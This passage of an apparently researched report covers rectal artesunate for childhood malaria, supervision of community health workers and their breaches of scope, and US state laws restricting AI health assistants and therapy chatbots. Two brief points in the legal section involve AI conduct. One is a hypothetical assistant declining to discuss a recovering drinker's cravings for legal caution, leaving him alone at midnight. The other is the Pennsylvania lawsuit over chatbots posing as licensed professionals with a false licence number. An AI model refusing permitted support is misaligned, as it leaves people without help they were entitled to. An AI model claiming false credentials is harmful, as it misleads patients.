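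Jarolimova and colleagues also found that children who reached the Bugoye health centre were no more likely to have improved than children who didn't. The study was small, and families may have stayed at home because the child was already getting better. But the CHWs may also have referred children who would have recovered anyway, or the health centre may have done little for those who needed help. A much larger three-country study of a drug that CHWs give before referral had the same problem.

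### Rectal artesunate and the CARAMAL study

A child with severe malaria can die within hours and often can't swallow tablets. A community health worker isn't allowed to inject her, but can give her artesunate, a fast-acting malaria drug, as a suppository. One dose doesn't cure the infection, but it gives her time to reach a facility that can provide at least 24 hours of injections followed by a three-day course of tablets.

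The main evidence for rectal artesunate is a placebo-controlled trial in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania, published in 2009. The drug reduced deaths in young children by about a quarter, and it roughly halved the risk of death or permanent disability among children who took more than six hours to reach a facility. Lengeler, Burri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Community access to rectal artesunate for malaria (CARAMAL)* that 87% of patients in the African sites arrived, some of them with transport the trial provided. The CARAMAL project, which they describe, set out to learn what would happen without such help.

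From 2018 to 2020, UNICEF and local health authorities introduced rectal artesunate suppositories in parts of the DRC, Nigeria and Uganda. Researchers followed children under five who had a fever, a positive malaria test and at least one danger sign, and visited them at home after 28 days. *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2022) reports these results for 6,286 children.

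| | DRC | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen by a CHW, not a primary health centre | 4% | 53% | 100% |
| Received the drug, once it was available | 88% | 52% | 70% |
| Completed referral (whole study) | 65% | 41% | 57% |
| Died within 28 days, before the drug arrived | 6.6% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Died within 28 days, after the drug arrived | 6.7% | 16.1% | 0.7% |

The DRC's referral rate is weak evidence about CHWs, because nurses and other staff at health centres made nearly all the referrals there. In both the DRC and Nigeria, children who had received the drug were less likely to complete referral. The researchers think a quick improvement may have persuaded some families that the danger had passed. The pattern was similar earlier in Rukungiri, where only 3 of 63 children given the suppository in the area with more malaria arrived at a health centre.

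Even children who reached hospital often didn't get full treatment. None of the 177 Nigerian children followed into hospital received the tablets there, though some may have left with a prescription. In the DRC, 64% of the children followed into hospital received both the injections and the tablets.

WHO acted on early results before the main paper came out. In January 2022, its *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* advised countries that had not introduced the drug to wait, and countries already using it to review their programmes and hold off expanding them. Critics called this a moratorium, though it did not bind any government. Sales of the suppositories more than halved between 2021 and 2022, partly because of WHO's advice, according to the workshop report *Severe malaria intervention status in Nigeria*.

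The sharpest criticism came from the malaria researchers Watson, Peto and White (2023) in *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate*. CARAMAL compared deaths before and after the drug was introduced, but in Nigeria much else changed too. The earlier period covered only the end of one rainy season, while the later one ran into the COVID-19 pandemic. More of the children in the later period also came through primary health centres, which tended to see sicker patients.

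Watson and colleagues also objected to comparing children who got the drug with children who didn't. In Nigeria, 19.7% of those who got it died, compared with 7.7% of those who didn't. But supplies were short, and a health worker with two suppositories left would probably save them for the sickest children. The drug would then appear to increase deaths because it went to the children most likely to die. Many of the extra deaths came within 48 hours, when a drug that kills malaria parasites quickly should have been helping.

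Their last objection was to a calculation that appeared to show the drug tripling the odds of death in the DRC. The calculation adjusted for whether the child completed referral, as if that were a fixed trait like age. But the drug can affect completion, because it works partly by keeping children alive until they arrive, and a child who dies on the way counts as not having completed referral. Without that adjustment, the odds of death were about double with the drug, and the result was compatible with no effect.

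The CARAMAL team conceded this last point in *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no "magic bullet" in weak health systems* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2023). They denied having claimed that the drug caused the extra deaths. The team could not have run a randomised trial because local authorities had decided who got the drug and would not have accepted a delay for some villages. They thought the important question was whether bias could have hidden a large benefit, and they were sure it could not.

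The critics have the stronger case on that question. The analysis for Nigeria adjusted for convulsions and for where the child was first seen, but for little else about how ill the child was, so bias could easily have hidden a benefit. We can't tell from the study whether the drug saved lives in these places, so the original paper's conclusion that it had "no beneficial effect on child survival" went too far. Neither side disputes that many children never completed referral.

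WHO has since moved towards the critics. *WHO Update on Rectal Artesunate for Pre-referral Treatment in Children* (Olumese, 2023) reports that an independent review commissioned by WHO found the CARAMAL study open to several biases and its results on deaths and referral hard to interpret. WHO's updated advice in July 2023 also cited Zambia, where deaths among children with severe malaria fell from 3.1% to 0.1% in two districts that received intensive support. Like CARAMAL, this was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the critics' caution applies to it too.

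The review took drug resistance seriously as a possible harm. In Uganda, a genetic marker of partial resistance appeared in 20% of the children tested who had received the drug and not completed referral, and in 6.2% of those who had gone straight to a referral facility without it. The numbers were small and the children were not a random sample, but a single dose without further treatment could plausibly breed resistant parasites.

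WHO recommends rectal artesunate for children under six with suspected severe malaria where injections aren't available, provided they go on to full treatment. Its field guide, *Pre-referral treatment with rectal artesunate of children with suspected severe malaria* (2023), explains how to introduce the drug. Countries that use it are also meant to strengthen the whole route from the village to the hospital ward. Families have the most to gain from the extra time the drug provides where that route is weakest, but children there are also less likely to complete treatment.

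### When the family cannot go

Some families won't reach a hospital, however good the advice. WHO's treatment guidelines for severe malaria include instructions for this situation. If referral is impossible after the first suppository, rectal treatment continues until the child can swallow, and then the child takes a full course of tablets. Olumese notes that this guidance is based on expert opinion because there is too little evidence on repeated rectal doses.

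WHO has a more detailed fallback for babies under two months, who are too young for iCCM and whom CHWs refer for almost any illness. Infections kill babies of this age quickly, and many families refuse hospital because of the cost or the distance. In 2015 WHO issued a guideline on what to do then. CHWs look for danger signs during home visits after the birth and urge the family to seek care. A trained health worker, usually a nurse at a local clinic, then examines the baby and follows one of these courses:

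- **Critically ill**, for example unconscious, convulsing or unable to feed at all: the baby gets a first dose of antibiotics and must go to hospital. The simplified outpatient treatment is not meant for these babies.
- **Severe infection**, with signs such as poor feeding, a temperature of 38°C or more or below 35.5°C, or severe chest indrawing: the health worker recommends hospital. If the family refuses or can't go, the baby gets a daily gentamicin injection for either two or seven days, with amoxicillin by mouth twice a day for seven days.
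- **Fast breathing only**, at 60 breaths a minute or more: a baby in the first week of life should go to hospital, but can have seven days of oral amoxicillin if the family refuses. An older baby gets the amoxicillin without a referral.

The health worker has to offer the referral first. If the family declines, she may treat the baby with only the drugs the guideline specifies. She still has a duty to the baby after the refusal, so she keeps checking on the baby and urges the family again to go to hospital if the baby gets worse.

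The African Neonatal Sepsis Trial tested simplified treatments of this kind in the DRC, Kenya and Nigeria on more than 3,500 babies with severe infection whose families could not or would not take them to hospital. Treatment failed in 5% to 8% of babies in each group, and courses with fewer injections did about as well as two injections a day for a week. All the babies received antibiotics as outpatients, so the trial can't show how many more would have recovered in hospital.

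## Who supervises lay health workers, and do they keep to their limits?

Under WHO's fallback for sick newborns, a health worker may treat a severe infection at the clinic only if the family has refused hospital care. If she gives the injection without first offering hospital care, the family probably won't know that she broke a rule. Lay health workers are even harder to check because they do so much of their work in people's homes. Someone with more training has to find out what they do there, and someone has to be able to act on the findings.

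### What supervisors have to do

The Ohio Administrative Code describes the supervisor's job in detail. While a CHW is doing a delegated nursing task, a registered nurse must be continually available to her, in person or by phone or video. The nurse needn't watch every visit, but she must keep evaluating and documenting whether the patient's nursing needs are being met, how well the CHW is doing the task, whether the CHW needs more instruction, and whether to withdraw the delegation. If she finds the CHW doing the task wrongly, she must intervene immediately.

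A nurse may supervise no more than five CHWs at once. When deciding how many to take on, she must consider how ill the patients are, how reliable each CHW is and how far apart the CHWs work. If she couldn't reach a patient's home in time, she must also consider whether emergency help could.

Much of this supervision depends on what the CHW tells the nurse. The CHW must report every error and every departure from the nurse's directions. If the CHW thinks a task could harm the patient or wasn't properly authorised, she must raise this with the nurse and may decline to do it.

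These duties apply only to nursing tasks, so unless the employer provides a supervisor, a lay health worker may not have one when a client asks about his pills.

In Neno, a mountainous rural district of Malawi, senior community health workers (CHWs) supervise the others. *Qualitative assessment of community health workers’ perspective on their motivation* (Ndambo, Munyaneza and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme with more than 1,000 CHWs, who train for five days and then visit 20 to 40 households each at least once a month. A senior CHW oversees 10 to 15 of them and looks after about 15 households of her own. She makes spot checks every quarter, and the CHWs bring problems to her at regular meetings. She refers any she can't solve to a site supervisor. CHWs valued the arrangement, but some older CHWs would not take instructions from a senior with less experience.

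Scheduled meetings with a supervisor are little help to a worker who needs an answer right away. *Home visits for preterm/low birthweight infants in South Africa* (Cooper, Kallon and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 qualitative studies of home-visiting programmes for mothers and young children. One home visitor said her supervisor had never gone into the field with her, so when she got stuck in someone's home, she had to wait for the next clinic meeting to ask about it.

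Supervisors can give advice quickly by phone. Alaska's health aides rely on calls and video to consult a provider, who can decide what to do when a case falls outside their standing orders. But a supervisor can't easily check a worker's conduct by phone. A supervisor of breastfeeding counsellors in South Africa called phone support "not effective at all", because counsellors tell you only what they think you need to know.

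### Supervision as a condition of payment

In the United States, public insurers set their own supervision terms. In an August 2007 letter to state Medicaid directors, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services made supervision a condition of payment for peer support, along with care coordination and training that leads to a credential. The supervisor must be a competent mental health professional, as defined by each state. Supervision can range from direct oversight to periodic consultation about a client's care.

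Medicare, which insures older and disabled people, introduced payment codes for similar work in 2024. Its community health integration codes cover CHWs who help patients with problems such as housing, food or transport that interfere with their treatment. The principal illness navigation codes cover help for people with a serious illness, and one version is for peer support. A doctor or other practitioner sees the patient first and then bills for the worker's time each month. Medicare requires only "general supervision", which means the practitioner directs the work overall but need not be present.

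| Arrangement | Supervisor | Frequency | Workers per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, delegated nursing tasks | Registered nurse | Continually available | At most 5 at once |
| Neno, Malawi | Senior CHW | Quarterly spot checks and regular meetings | 10 to 15 |
| Medicaid peer support | Mental health professional, as the state defines it | Left to the state | No federal limit |
| Medicare codes | Billing practitioner | No fixed interval | No limit |

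An insurer can check whether a claim names a supervisor and whether the hours add up, but it would have trouble telling from the claim whether a peer specialist had talked someone out of a medicine. A supervisor who reads the notes has a similar problem. For *A Qualitative Review of Community Health Workers’ Training, Supervision, and Service Delivery*, Boustani, Frazier and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine community health workers (CHWs) in San Bernardino, California, and six people who managed or worked with them. One CHW complained that she couldn't sign her own notes without a countersignature. Another wanted her supervisor to come on home visits, take notes and tell her afterwards what the supervisor had noticed.

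### Who can punish a breach

A certifying board can take away a worker's title and, in some places, permission to do certain tasks. Ohio's nursing board can reprimand a CHW, restrict what she does, or suspend or revoke her certificate, and she can ask for a hearing. The rules also allow fines of up to $500, but only for fraud in training exams or certificate applications.

Ohio holds nurses and employers responsible as well as CHWs. A nurse is accountable for what she delegates and how she supervises it, and the law forbids anyone to employ a CHW to practise nursing without authority. The board can discipline a CHW who is convicted of a misdemeanour committed while giving care. If the court dismisses the charge without deciding whether she did it, the board has to hold its own inquiry.

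A certification rule may do little by itself. According to older accounts, Texas required paid CHWs to be certified but gave no one a way to enforce the requirement. Under a rule like that, a worker without a certificate has more to fear from an employer who won't hire her or an insurer who won't pay than from the state.

Employers can usually act fastest, because they can retrain a worker, move her or dismiss her. But the supervisor may work for a different organisation, and may then only be able to report a breach. Insurers can refuse a claim or ask for their money back, which punishes the clinic more directly than the worker.

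In Nigeria, the national Standing Orders also give legal protection to workers who follow them. A worker who treats a patient the orders require her to refer presumably loses that protection if the patient is harmed. Ajisegiri, Abimbola and colleagues (2023), in *We just have to help*, found that many workers treated such patients anyway.

Managers can't punish breaches they don't know about. In Kenya, researchers asked people at several levels of the health system which treatments CHWs had taken on informally. In two of the three study sites, CHWs and their clients mentioned injections and deliveries, among other things. The managers mentioned none. They may have been protecting their staff or themselves, or they may not have known.

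### Does supervision improve the work?

Health programmes spend heavily on supervision. Recipients of grants from the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, budgeted $311 million for it in the 2018–2020 funding cycle. That figure comes from *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices* (Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2022), which reviews 81 studies from 36 low- and middle-income countries.

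Routine supervision of nurses, doctors and other professionals raised correct practice by a median of 10.7 percentage points compared with no intervention. If 40% of patients had been getting the right treatment, for example, about 51% would get it afterwards. Results varied widely, and adding supervision to other measures such as training produced a median gain of only about 4 points.

The review found only four eligible studies of supervision for lay health workers, and their results differed too much to give a useful average. In one trial, monthly supervision of lay workers was 7.5 points better than supervision every two months. But extra visits showed no clear benefit among professionals.

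How supervisors worked seemed to matter more than how often they visited. Supervision of professionals worked better when supervisors solved problems together with staff, and when somebody supervised the supervisors. Checklists and training for supervisors made no clear difference, but many of the studies were weak, so this evidence isn't a good reason for a programme to stop using checklists.

An earlier review, *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries* (Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues, 2014), found that supervision was often weak and that little was known about how much was enough. *What do we know about community-based health worker programs?* (Scott, Beckham and colleagues, 2018) adds that punitive supervision can demotivate CHWs. Such supervision might also make them less willing to admit overstepping their limits, which would be a serious problem for a system like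 Ohio's that relies on their reports.

*The effect of supervision on community health workers’ effectiveness with households* (Rotheram-Borus, le Roux and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative trial of supervision for community health workers (CHWs). The trial randomly assigned eight clinics in a poor rural district of South Africa's Eastern Cape to usual or enhanced supervision. The government had already hired the CHWs, and all of them got the same extra month of training, so the trial mainly compared the supervision they received afterwards.

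Under usual supervision, CHWs were meant to spend four days a week visiting homes and report to the clinic on the fifth. Nobody checked on them in the field, and the researchers could not get records of the visits. In the other group, two experienced supervisors from a charity oversaw 20 CHWs. The CHWs logged each visit on a phone that recorded their location, and a supervisor visited unannounced about once every two weeks. These CHWs also got backpacks with scales, thermometers and a few supplies.

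At each follow-up, 7% to 9% of mothers whose CHWs had usual supervision said a CHW had visited them, compared with 62% to 77% of mothers whose CHWs had enhanced supervision.

The effect on health was much less clear. The researchers had decided in advance to call the programme a success only if at least three of 13 outcomes improved significantly. Only one did, which was how well mothers with HIV said they took their medicine. Breastfeeding at six months was more common with enhanced supervision (49% against 40%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Eleven of the 13 results favoured enhanced supervision. The researchers calculated that this would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, but they did so after seeing the results.

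Several things may explain why so many extra visits achieved so little. Mothers in the district drank less, had less depression and breastfed more than the researchers had expected, which left less to improve. The charity had also got better results in earlier studies, where it chose its own CHWs and could dismiss those who did poorly. In this study, its supervisors could not discipline or dismiss anyone and had to report problems to government supervisors.

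So close supervision can get CHWs to do their visits. But the trial did not measure whether CHWs kept to their scope during those visits, and Rowe and colleagues do not report scope breaches separately. We therefore still mostly have to guess whether supervision prevents breaches. A supervisor who drops in unannounced would probably notice a CHW giving injections, but a CHW can more easily hold back out-of-scope advice while the supervisor is in the room.

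### Workers who treat when the rule says refer

Some of the best evidence on breaches comes from workers' accounts of their own. Ajisegiri and colleagues surveyed 77 CHWs at 13 primary health care facilities in Nigeria in 2019 and held interviews and group discussions. Most Nigerian CHWs have two or three years of training, so they aren't strictly lay workers, but a written scope limits them in much the same way.

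The CHWs knew that the Standing Orders require them to refer patients with high blood pressure, but some treated it anyway, within limits they set themselves. One group said they gave "mild" drugs, such as amlodipine, but not stronger ones. One CHW said she first tried to lower moderately high blood pressure and referred the patient if that failed. In the survey, 44% said they routinely prescribed drugs for high blood pressure or diabetes.

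Some CHWs said they did this simply to help people who needed treatment, and others said they had learned how from years of working beside doctors. An official worried that patients would lose respect for a facility that kept sending them elsewhere. Only 36% of the CHWs worked somewhere with a doctor.

Many CHWs also said that when they referred a patient, the hospital never sent back the form explaining what it had done. The form was supposed to help the CHW continue the patient's care and learn from the case. They phoned patients or went to the hospital to find out what had happened, and some then decided on the next treatment themselves.

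Ghana has a similar problem in mental health care. In 2011 it had 11 practising psychiatrists for nearly 25 million people. To fill some of the gap, it trained community mental health officers, who find cases, visit homes, offer support and refer people to more qualified staff. They are not supposed to prescribe. In *Task shifting*, Agyapong, Osei and colleagues (2015) surveyed 74 of these officers and found that all but one prescribed medicine at least sometimes, and about 40% did so often or always.

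Like the Nigerian CHWs, these officers have more training than most lay workers, including a year in mental health. The sample also favoured people the researchers could easily reach, including many at a conference. Even so, 73 out of 74 is a high figure for something the job description rules out.

The officers seemed to understand their job. More than 90% said they clearly understood their job description, and 84% said clear treatment protocols guided their work. One wrote that they were meant to assist with treatment, but had assessed and treated every case "since the CPN [community psychiatric nurse] died". Another had given a patient an injection to stop a seizure while the person in charge was away, despite knowing that officers weren't supposed to.

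In the survey, 73% of the officers said their patients would likely have got some mental health care without them, so it is unclear whether the patients had nobody else. That care might have been far away, late or poor, or might have come from a traditional healer. But some officers may also have prescribed because it was quicker than referring, or because they were confident they could. Four in five said they were confident treating schizophrenia.

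Few of the officers worked closely with anyone who was allowed to prescribe. 4% worked closely with a psychiatrist, and 23% with a clinical psychiatric officer, a more highly trained colleague who may prescribe from a limited list. An officer who wanted to follow the rule would often have had to refer a patient to someone they rarely dealt with.

### Distance and money in Kenya

In *Perceptions of health stakeholders on task shifting and motivation*, Ochieng, Akunja and colleagues (2014) compared three parts of Kenya and did not find that CHWs who live near a clinic break the rules least. Missing clinics therefore can't be the whole explanation.

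| Site | Average distance to a health facility | Treatments CHWs said they had taken on |
|---|---|---|
| Nomadic area, Garissa | Over 50 km | Treating diseases, deliveries, injections |
| Farming area, Butere | 2 to 5 km | None |
| Urban-edge slum, Nyalenda | Under 2 km | Treating diseases, deliveries, injections, immunisation, blood tests, circumcision |

In Garissa, distance and civil unrest kept many people from care. CHWs there treated malaria and pneumonia because people asked them to and there was often nowhere else to go. In Nyalenda, CHWs also said they were meeting a need, but money was a stronger motive. They were volunteers, and one said life was too expensive to work for free. Their neighbours would pay for an injection but not for advice on hygiene.

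This was a small interview study, and CHWs in Butere may have been less willing to admit to breaking the rules, but their clients didn't report any informal treatment either. A new clinic might reduce the breaches in Garissa. Nyalenda already has a clinic nearby, so paying CHWs would probably do more there.

### Requests that a worker can't meet

The CHWs in Neno had little opportunity to treat people without permission, because the programme didn't give them the medicines. Clients asked for painkillers and contraceptives, and some walked a long way to the hospital just for painkillers. One CHW said the community expected CHWs to keep such things in stock. Ndambo and colleagues held group discussions with 90 CHWs and senior CHWs, and don't report any of them supplying their own medicines.

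They took on other kinds of work instead. They answered questions about malaria and cancer, which their training hadn't covered, and sent people to a doctor when the questions got too hard. They settled arguments between husbands and wives. One dug a latrine for a man too weak to do it himself, and another hired a motorbike to get a patient to hospital. A few of these acts may have gone beyond the CHW's scope, but most were kindnesses that left the CHWs with less time for their own households. The untrained health advice carries more risk, and a programme can't prevent it the way it can keep painkillers out of a CHW's bag, because neighbours will still ask her questions.

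Lay health workers find it harder to keep to their limits when they live near their patients. A South African mother said she was in touch with her CHW "all the time" because the CHW lived nearby, presumably including some evenings and weekends. Cooper and colleagues found that many home visitors struggled to keep boundaries and that this hurt their wellbeing. While visiting a breastfeeding mother who had no food, one home visitor remembered going hungry as a child and could not see herself just saying that it was difficult and leaving. Ohio's rule on what a CHW may text a patient about doesn't limit when she may text.

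The San Bernardino CHWs were under similar strain, although they worked in a city with hospitals. Nine of the 15 people interviewed said unclear limits on the role caused stress. One CHW had met a student who hallucinated, a problem she knew was beyond her scope. Another had almost given a family money for rent.

A person who worked with the CHWs said they found it hard to hand a client over, especially when the provider didn't respond. This is weak evidence because none of the CHWs quoted in the study says the same, but it is consistent with what the Nigerian CHWs said about their missing forms. A CHW whose referral goes unanswered has kept to her scope, but she still has to see the client the next week, which gives her a reason to try something herself.

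### Would telling them the rule help?

Some mistakes come from not knowing enough. Nigerian CHWs disagreed, sometimes within the same facility, about what counted as high blood pressure. One group thought that any blood sugar above 5.9 millimoles per litre meant diabetes, although the usual cut-off for a fasting test is 7. Those workers could be giving diabetes drugs to people who don't have diabetes. A one-page wall chart would help. CHWs and their managers in San Bernardino wanted something similar, a flowchart showing when to step in and when to refer. Training would also help the Nigerian CHWs, since more of them were doing most of these tasks than had been trained for them.

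The officer in Ghana whose nurse had died already knew the rule, so a chart wouldn't have helped. The same is true of the Nigerian CHWs who could recite the instruction to refer, and probably of most of those in Garissa and Nyalenda. In each case the next step in the rule was missing, too far away or too costly for the worker to take. More training on the rule would do little to help these workers follow it.

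Researchers in all three countries suggest bringing at least some of the informal work within the rules. Ajisegiri and colleagues think it would be short-sighted to try to stop this work, and want Nigeria to authorise, train and supervise CHWs to treat high blood pressure and diabetes. Agyapong and colleagues suggest that Ghana consider teaching its officers to prescribe common psychiatric drugs. Ochieng and colleagues think that some treatment by CHWs is inevitable, particularly in nomadic areas, and that Kenya should accredit the training and regulate the tasks.

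Several Nigerian officials disagreed. They thought CHWs were not trained well enough to treat these conditions, and wanted them to screen and refer. They have a point, because none of the three studies measured what happened to the patients. When workers break a rule, it shows that the rule doesn't fit their circumstances, but not that breaking it is safe. A CHW who starts someone on amlodipine may prevent a stroke, or may miss the kidney disease causing the high blood pressure.

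The officials' position also depends on a working referral system, and in Nigeria even the paperwork often failed. One CHW described going to the hospital to collect the form for a patient she had referred. The patient had recovered by then, but staff told the CHW that the doctor hadn't signed the form yet.

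## What does the law now let an AI health assistant do?

A written document sets out what a Nigerian community health worker may do, and it does not allow her to treat high blood pressure. No single document sets the limits for an AI health assistant. What it may do depends on three bodies of law that developed separately. First, US states protect the titles and work of licensed professions. Second, regulators in the United States and Europe control medical devices, which can include software. Third, Utah has given a few companies special permission to test AI in work that normally needs a licence.

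State legislatures have been the most active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Most bills fail, but *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) cites Manatt Health figures showing that governors in 22 states had signed 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July.

### State laws on AI therapy

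The strictest of the new state laws concern mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six, leaving out Colorado and Maine and adding Utah. The laws differ so much that "ban" is a poor description of some of them.

The table below draws on the statutes of five states. For Maine, it relies on a summary by the law firm Orrick, and for Tennessee, on Moen and a legal post on LexBlog (2026).

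| State | What the law restricts | Main exemptions | Penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Peer support, religious counselling, self-help materials | Up to $10,000 per violation; state licensing department |
| Rhode Island | The same, with a narrower definition of therapy | As in Illinois, plus research and federally cleared tools | No set fine for offering therapy; state health office investigates |
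| Maine | The same | Approved research, federally authorised tools | Unfair trade practices law; licensing board |
| Vermont | Companies offering mental health services that no professional provides | Approved research | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
| Nevada | Claiming that an AI can provide mental health care, or offering one "specifically programmed" to do so | Self-help products that don't claim to be professional care | Up to $15,000 per violation; state public health division |
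| Colorado | Clinicians' use of AI, and wording that implies licensed therapy | Wellness tools that carry a notice | Licensing boards; consumer protection law |
| Tennessee | Advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional | Anything that makes no such claim | $5,000 per violation; private lawsuits |

Illinois, Rhode Island, Maine and Vermont allow only people to provide therapy. Nevada bars only AI systems built to provide it. Tennessee's law is a single sentence about advertising, so it doesn't stop a company from offering a chatbot that does everything a therapist does, as long as the company doesn't advertise it that way.

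Colorado is the hardest to classify because its law is narrower than some descriptions of it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), the limits on providing therapy apply only to people whom the state allows to practise psychotherapy. Everyone else, including a technology company, faces only limits on wording. Nobody may use a phrase in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs" that implies its answers come from a licensed therapist or are as good as one's, or that its conversations are as confidential as therapy. A company that employs no therapists and avoids such phrases doesn't break this law, although other Colorado laws on unlicensed practice might still apply. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes the law more broadly, as a prohibition on AI therapy chatbots, and Gretchen Rydin, who sponsored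 it, told Digital Health Insights (2026) that it prohibits using AI to provide therapy independently.

Six of the seven laws had taken effect by mid-August 2026, and Rhode Island's probably had too. Under its bill, the law took effect on passage in June, but Becker's gives the date as January 2027.

### Does an AI count as a peer?

Peer specialists work without a clinical licence, so the new laws might forbid them from encouraging people in distress unless peer support is exempt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. That definition alone would cover most peer support, so the Act exempts it. The Act defines peer support as services from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or recovery that offer encouragement, understanding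 and guidance without clinical intervention.

An AI health assistant can produce encouragement and guidance, but it has no personal experience of recovery. A company therefore can't use this exemption by calling its product a peer, even if the product's messages match a peer specialist's word for word. The exemption also doesn't cover a chatbot that a peer-run charity gives its clients to use overnight, because no individual is providing the service. Rhode Island's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) has nearly the same definition but adds recovery from gambling.

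Vermont took the opposite approach to peer specialists. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists peer support providers and peer recovery support specialists as mental health professionals, alongside doctors and psychologists, and counts "ongoing recovery support" as a kind of therapeutic communication. Vermont is no more permissive than Illinois toward AI peers, but it lets human peer specialists, like the other listed professionals, use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if they stay within their own scope and review and approve the service.

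The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) doesn't mention peer support. The omission may not matter, because the bill covers only care that licensed or otherwise credentialed professionals typically provide within their own scopes of practice. Massachusetts used the same drafting method for CHWs, and it has the same drawback in Nevada, where a developer who wants to know what a chatbot may do has to look up what psychologists, counsellors and social workers do.

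### One message in five states

Suppose a man who stopped drinking six weeks ago tells an AI health assistant, "I nearly drank tonight." The assistant replies that this sounds hard, asks what stopped him, and suggests calling someone he trusts. A peer specialist could send the same reply in any of these states.

In Tennessee, the reply is lawful under the new Act because it isn't presented as coming from a professional. In Colorado, it probably counts as coaching or reflection, which the law exempts if the product doesn't diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly tells users that it can't replace clinical care.

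In Nevada, whether the reply is legal depends on what the developer built. A general-purpose chatbot that receives this message isn't "specifically programmed" to give addiction counselling, but an app designed to counsel people through relapses probably is, so the same reply from the app would probably break the law.

Illinois law is less clear. The reply is meant to improve the man's behavioural health, so it could count as therapy. The company's best defence is the exemption for self-help materials and educational resources that don't purport to offer therapy. The exemption plainly covers a workbook about cravings, but it's harder to say whether it covers a conversation about this man's cravings. A cautious company might have its assistant decline to discuss them, which would avoid a fine but leave him to deal with them alone at midnight.

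Vermont's definition of mental health services gives the company a different defence. It covers services that work through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about a diagnosis or treatment. On a literal reading, a reply that only comforts him isn't a mental health service, but one that tells him to stop taking his anti-craving medicine probably is. If courts read the definition this way, Vermont's limit will be close to the limit on advice in most lay health workers' scopes. But the Act's sponsors may have wanted a wider limit. Lynn Currier, who runs the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, told VTDigger that the aim was to prohibit independent therapy bots, whether they provide therapy explicitly or implicitly. She was particularly worried about products that are marketed as wellness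 tools but give diagnoses.

### What a clinician may hand over

Lay health workers can often do more when a professional delegates the task to them. These states differ in how much more they let an AI do under a therapist's supervision.

- Nevada allows clinicians to use AI only for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organising notes, and they must check the notes for accuracy.
- Illinois also lets an AI draft treatment recommendations that a professional then reviews and approves, but the AI may not have therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states".
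- Colorado allows an AI to take part in a therapeutic conversation if the clinician and the client are both there in real time.
- Rhode Island seems to allow an AI to talk to a client between appointments, if the client consents and already has a treatment relationship with the clinician. The clinician stays responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for the vendor's design or the system's outputs.

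Rhode Island's version most closely resembles how Ohio nurses delegate tasks, except in who is responsible for mistakes. A Rhode Island therapist can't judge an AI system's reliability as closely as an Ohio nurse can judge a simple task, so it is reasonable not to hold the therapist responsible for the system's design. The Act doesn't make the vendor responsible instead, though other laws may.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could be denying its residents a safe and effective new treatment. Nobody can know whether every future product will be safe and effective, but the objection is strong against Nevada in particular because the state makes no exception for research or for products that federal regulators have cleared. Good evidence therefore wouldn't help a developer there. Vermont and Rhode Island both make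 exceptions for cleared products. Vermont requires a mental health professional to prescribe or recommend them, which keeps a person involved while still letting patients use products that work.

Utah has a milder law for the same kind of chatbot, and it limits the business model more than the advice. According to Moen, a mental health chatbot in Utah must disclose that it is an AI before someone first uses it, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising. A company that has filed a safety policy with the state has a legal defence if the state accuses it of a violation.

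### False licences

None of the therapy laws would cover the question about the blood pressure pill, because dizziness isn't a mental health problem. Another type of state law might apply if the AI presented itself as a doctor when answering.

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, covers all the licensed health professions. It forbids an AI system's advertising or functions from using words that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can act on it. An assistant could tell the man to stop his pills without breaking this law, as long as nothing suggested that the advice came from a doctor.

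Rules of this kind are spreading through laws on companion chatbots, which people use for company or role play. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that lawmakers in the 12 states focused on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting children, handling crises, and preventing false claims about licensed services. Nine of the 12 laws take effect in 2027. Nebraska's law also bars a chatbot service from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care (Hooper Lundy, *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, 2026). In late October, New York, which already had such a law, added wider limits on how companion chatbots may behave with children (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

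Pennsylvania has acted without waiting for a new law. In February 2026, a task force in its Department of State began looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and in May the state sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a false Pennsylvania medical licence number is a key part of the state's case.

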